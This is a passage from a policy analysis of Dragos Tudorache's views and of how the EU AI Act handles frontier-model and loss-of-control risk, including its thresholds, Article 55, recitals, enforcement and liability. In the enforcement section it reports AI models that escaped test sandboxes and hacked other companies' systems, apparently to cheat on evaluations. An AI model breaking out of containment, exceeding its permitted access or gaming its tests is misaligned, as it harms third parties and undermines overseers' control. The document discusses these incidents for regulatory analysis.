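In the interview with Capgemini Research Institute, he came close to discussing existential risk without naming it. He said that AI would have a greater impact on mankind than any earlier technology, and he mentioned risks to democracy, truth and trust. He argued that however smart a machine is, "it's still a machine", and a human supervisor must verify what it recommends. He also expected that lawmakers would "have to rely on AI to regulate AI". The interviewer did not ask what happens when the supervisor can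 no longer judge the machine's work, a question that these remarks together raise and that is close to Hinton's worry. In his April interview with MIT Technology Review, where he recalled reading Bostrom, he had spoken of societies unprepared for the changes ahead.

Perhaps the topic shaped Tudorache's emphasis more than the audience did. He spoke of uses when explaining the Act, which deals mostly with uses, and of AGI when looking beyond it. This fits the end of the podcast and the speech of 12 March, which he chose to end on AGI although nobody had asked him about it and his colleagues talked mainly about rights and competitiveness. The speech also counts against the simple explanation that he suited his emphasis to his audience, with compliance for business and existential threats for a retired spy chief. The start of the podcast is harder to explain by topic, because there he gave existential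 threats as a reason for taking up AI, yet he left them out when the investor-relations interviewer asked why AI needed regulation.

Half a dozen edited interviews, each with different questions, are too few to distinguish between these explanations. None of the business interviewers asked him about loss of control, so his silence on it in those interviews is only weak evidence that he thought it unimportant.

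## Whether the AI Act deals with frontier risk as he said

In May 2024 Tudorache told One Decision that the AI Act dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, through a separate regime for models without a defined purpose. It had two tiers, and he said OpenAI would "certainly" be in the stricter one. Responsibility lay with whoever put a system on the market or made it high-risk through a "significant change", as in the scheme he had described to Allen in 2022. He also thought the Act had ended up settling "quite a lot" of the question of liability. He said "the proof of the pudding is in the eating" and did not guarantee that any of this would work.

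### How the two tiers came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by use. Under it, the makers of underlying models only had to cooperate with the companies that built products on them. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces how this changed. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, the national governments agreed to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but left the details for later. The duties still depended on use, so a developer could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

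Parliament kept the promise that Tudorache and his colleagues had made in April with its text of 14 June 2023. The text would require developers to test and analyse their foundation models and to document their data sources, the foreseeable risks and the results on standard tests, among much else, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*. It did not yet have two tiers.

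In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt foundation models and rely on codes of conduct instead. Supporters of the exemption said that the EU regulates no other product at the level of the model, and compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop people from hitting each other with it. The institute, which had published the pause letter, suspected that the three governments wanted to protect the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It answered that models are products too, because developers sell access to them, and that companies further down the chain cannot fix the developer's mistakes. It also pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

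The institute was campaigning, but it was right about who can repair a fault. Tudorache made much the same argument on the podcast. The hammer is a particularly poor comparison for loss of control, because in that case an AI system could cause harm without anyone directing it to.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, according to European Sources Online, two days before the podcast came out. Kutterer found that the deal drew on the substance of Parliament's text, the structure of the governments' text, and proposals from the Commission and Spain, which then chaired the Council. Tudorache was therefore right to say "we" when he described the choice of two tiers.

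Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, have further duties. The three governments did not get their exemption, but the deal kept codes in another form. A developer may follow an approved code to show that it complies with the law. A developer that doesn't follow one has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

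### What the stricter tier requires

A model enters the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this by showing that, given its capabilities, the model presents no systemic risk.

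A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) might be trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is just above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. With half as much text, the total would be 6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model.

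Suppose the developer of the larger model suspects that it can break into computer networks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it do dangerous things. The company must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it finds, perhaps by restricting who can use the model. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Article 55 does not set a level of risk above which the company must withhold the model.

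Tudorache's summary on the podcast was accurate but incomplete. He mentioned transparency, risk mitigation and incident reporting, but left out evaluation and cybersecurity. The Commission has since treated OpenAI as subject to the stricter duties, as he expected.

The count of operations is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can work it out before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Kutterer notes that the measure becomes less precise as hardware and model designs improve, since a later model can do more with the same number of operations. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

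### Loss of control in the recitals and the code

Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control. The closest wording is in Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties of their own.

Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that international work had identified. "Alignment" has its technical meaning here, unlike in Tudorache's speech of June 2023. The same list includes help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that make copies of themselves. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The recital does not mention extinction, and the largest event it describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". But its examples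 are not exhaustive, so a regulator could treat something worse as a systemic risk.

The 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more direct. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. They committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

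The company first judges what is acceptable, and often only it has the evidence. In November 2026 three campaign groups, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their request that the EU learn to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. Macfarlane had raised a similar worry with Tudorache when she spoke of firms marking their own homework.

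### The first months of enforcement

The stricter duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Tudorache had wanted a central European enforcer in 2022, and he got one for these models. Its evaluation unit is small, with 36 people according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

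The first hard case came before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. These failures of control were limited and everyone recovered, but they were the kind that Hinton and Bengio had warned about in 2023.

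The Commission has so far responded with questions. In late August it asked developers how they secure their models, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

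By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Four months is not long for a new regulator to establish facts that two companies hold, but some of Tudorache's former colleagues are impatient. Axel Voss, the German conservative, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his criticism alongside a New York Times finding that the AI Office had only about 40 people working on AI safety. Benifei told Soares that the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise.

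### Harm done before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes research, development and prototyping before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains the same exclusion. On a strict reading, an unreleased model being tested is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

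The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties, including those on loss of control, apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to hold a company that releases a model responsible for how it developed it. That would cover an accident with a model the company already sells or later releases. It could matter for OpenAI, since Stan describes Sol, one of the escaped models, as its flagship. It would not cover a model the company never releases. Yet Soares reports that the Commission faulted OpenAI for not submitting a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission evidently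 thinks the duty to report can cover accidents during testing.

Internal use is a separate difficulty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model can count as placed on the market even if it is not offered to customers, when the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory that uses its strongest unreleased model internally might therefore have duties under the Act, though a laboratory in California could reply that it has put nothing into service in Europe. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use, which suggests that they do not think the present rules are enough.

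Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedies suit products that are on sale. It can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that does little about a model nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He wanted regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

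Tudorache's account is weakest on models that have not been put on the market. In 2022 he had exempted people who only write the code. On the podcast he dropped that exemption, but he still described the duties as applying to anyone "developing and putting on the market" a powerful model. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so without a sale or a customer being involved. The company running them is known, but it is unclear whether its legal duties had begun.

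### Who pays for the damage

Tudorache's remark about liability conflates two kinds of responsibility. The Act sets out which company owes duties to the regulator and can be fined for breaching them, but not when a victim can claim compensation. A fine would not compensate a business whose servers an AI agent had broken into.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their claims, and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal was still pending when Tudorache spoke, and he said only that the Act had absorbed "quite a lot" of the subject. The Product Liability Directive remains, but Gori told Soares that it lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. That defence closely fits the case of an escaped AI agent, and Gori asked whether regulators should look instead at what the company had done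 to prevent the escape.

Benifei is among those who now want more. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed him in October about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. In the same episode, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Benifei, Voss and Kim van Sparrentak had all pointed to gaps in the law. All three members had signed the April 2023 call with Tudorache. Uuk added that neither people nor businesses in Europe are fully protected when large companies' experiments go wrong. Virkkunen maintained that the Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents, but she was talking about preventing harm, and a law that does this well can still leave victims without a remedy.

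### The objection about superintelligence

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, raised a more basic objection with members of the European Parliament in February 2026. Its head, Maxime Fournes, called the Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to build superintelligence. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Benifei, at the same meeting, called loss of control a real threat and said "We need to deal with the risk." In July 2023, Benifei had said that reality was about what happens today.

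Fournes is right about the original design, but the Act can apply more broadly than its drafters intended. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is general, Recital 110 ties those risks to a model's capabilities and autonomy, and the code lists loss of control as one of them. If the AI Office had good reason to think a new model might escape human control, it could use these duties to demand tests and safeguards, and ultimately keep the model off the European market.

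That reply works better for a single dangerous model than for a race between developers. Article 55 binds each developer separately and doesn't limit how capable a model may become. A company that slows down for safety may still lose ground to rivals, including those that keep their best models in-house. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about this, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That does not address Amodei's request for more time. Tudorache's phrase "not yet equipped", from May 2024, is closer to Fournes's position than to the spokesperson's.
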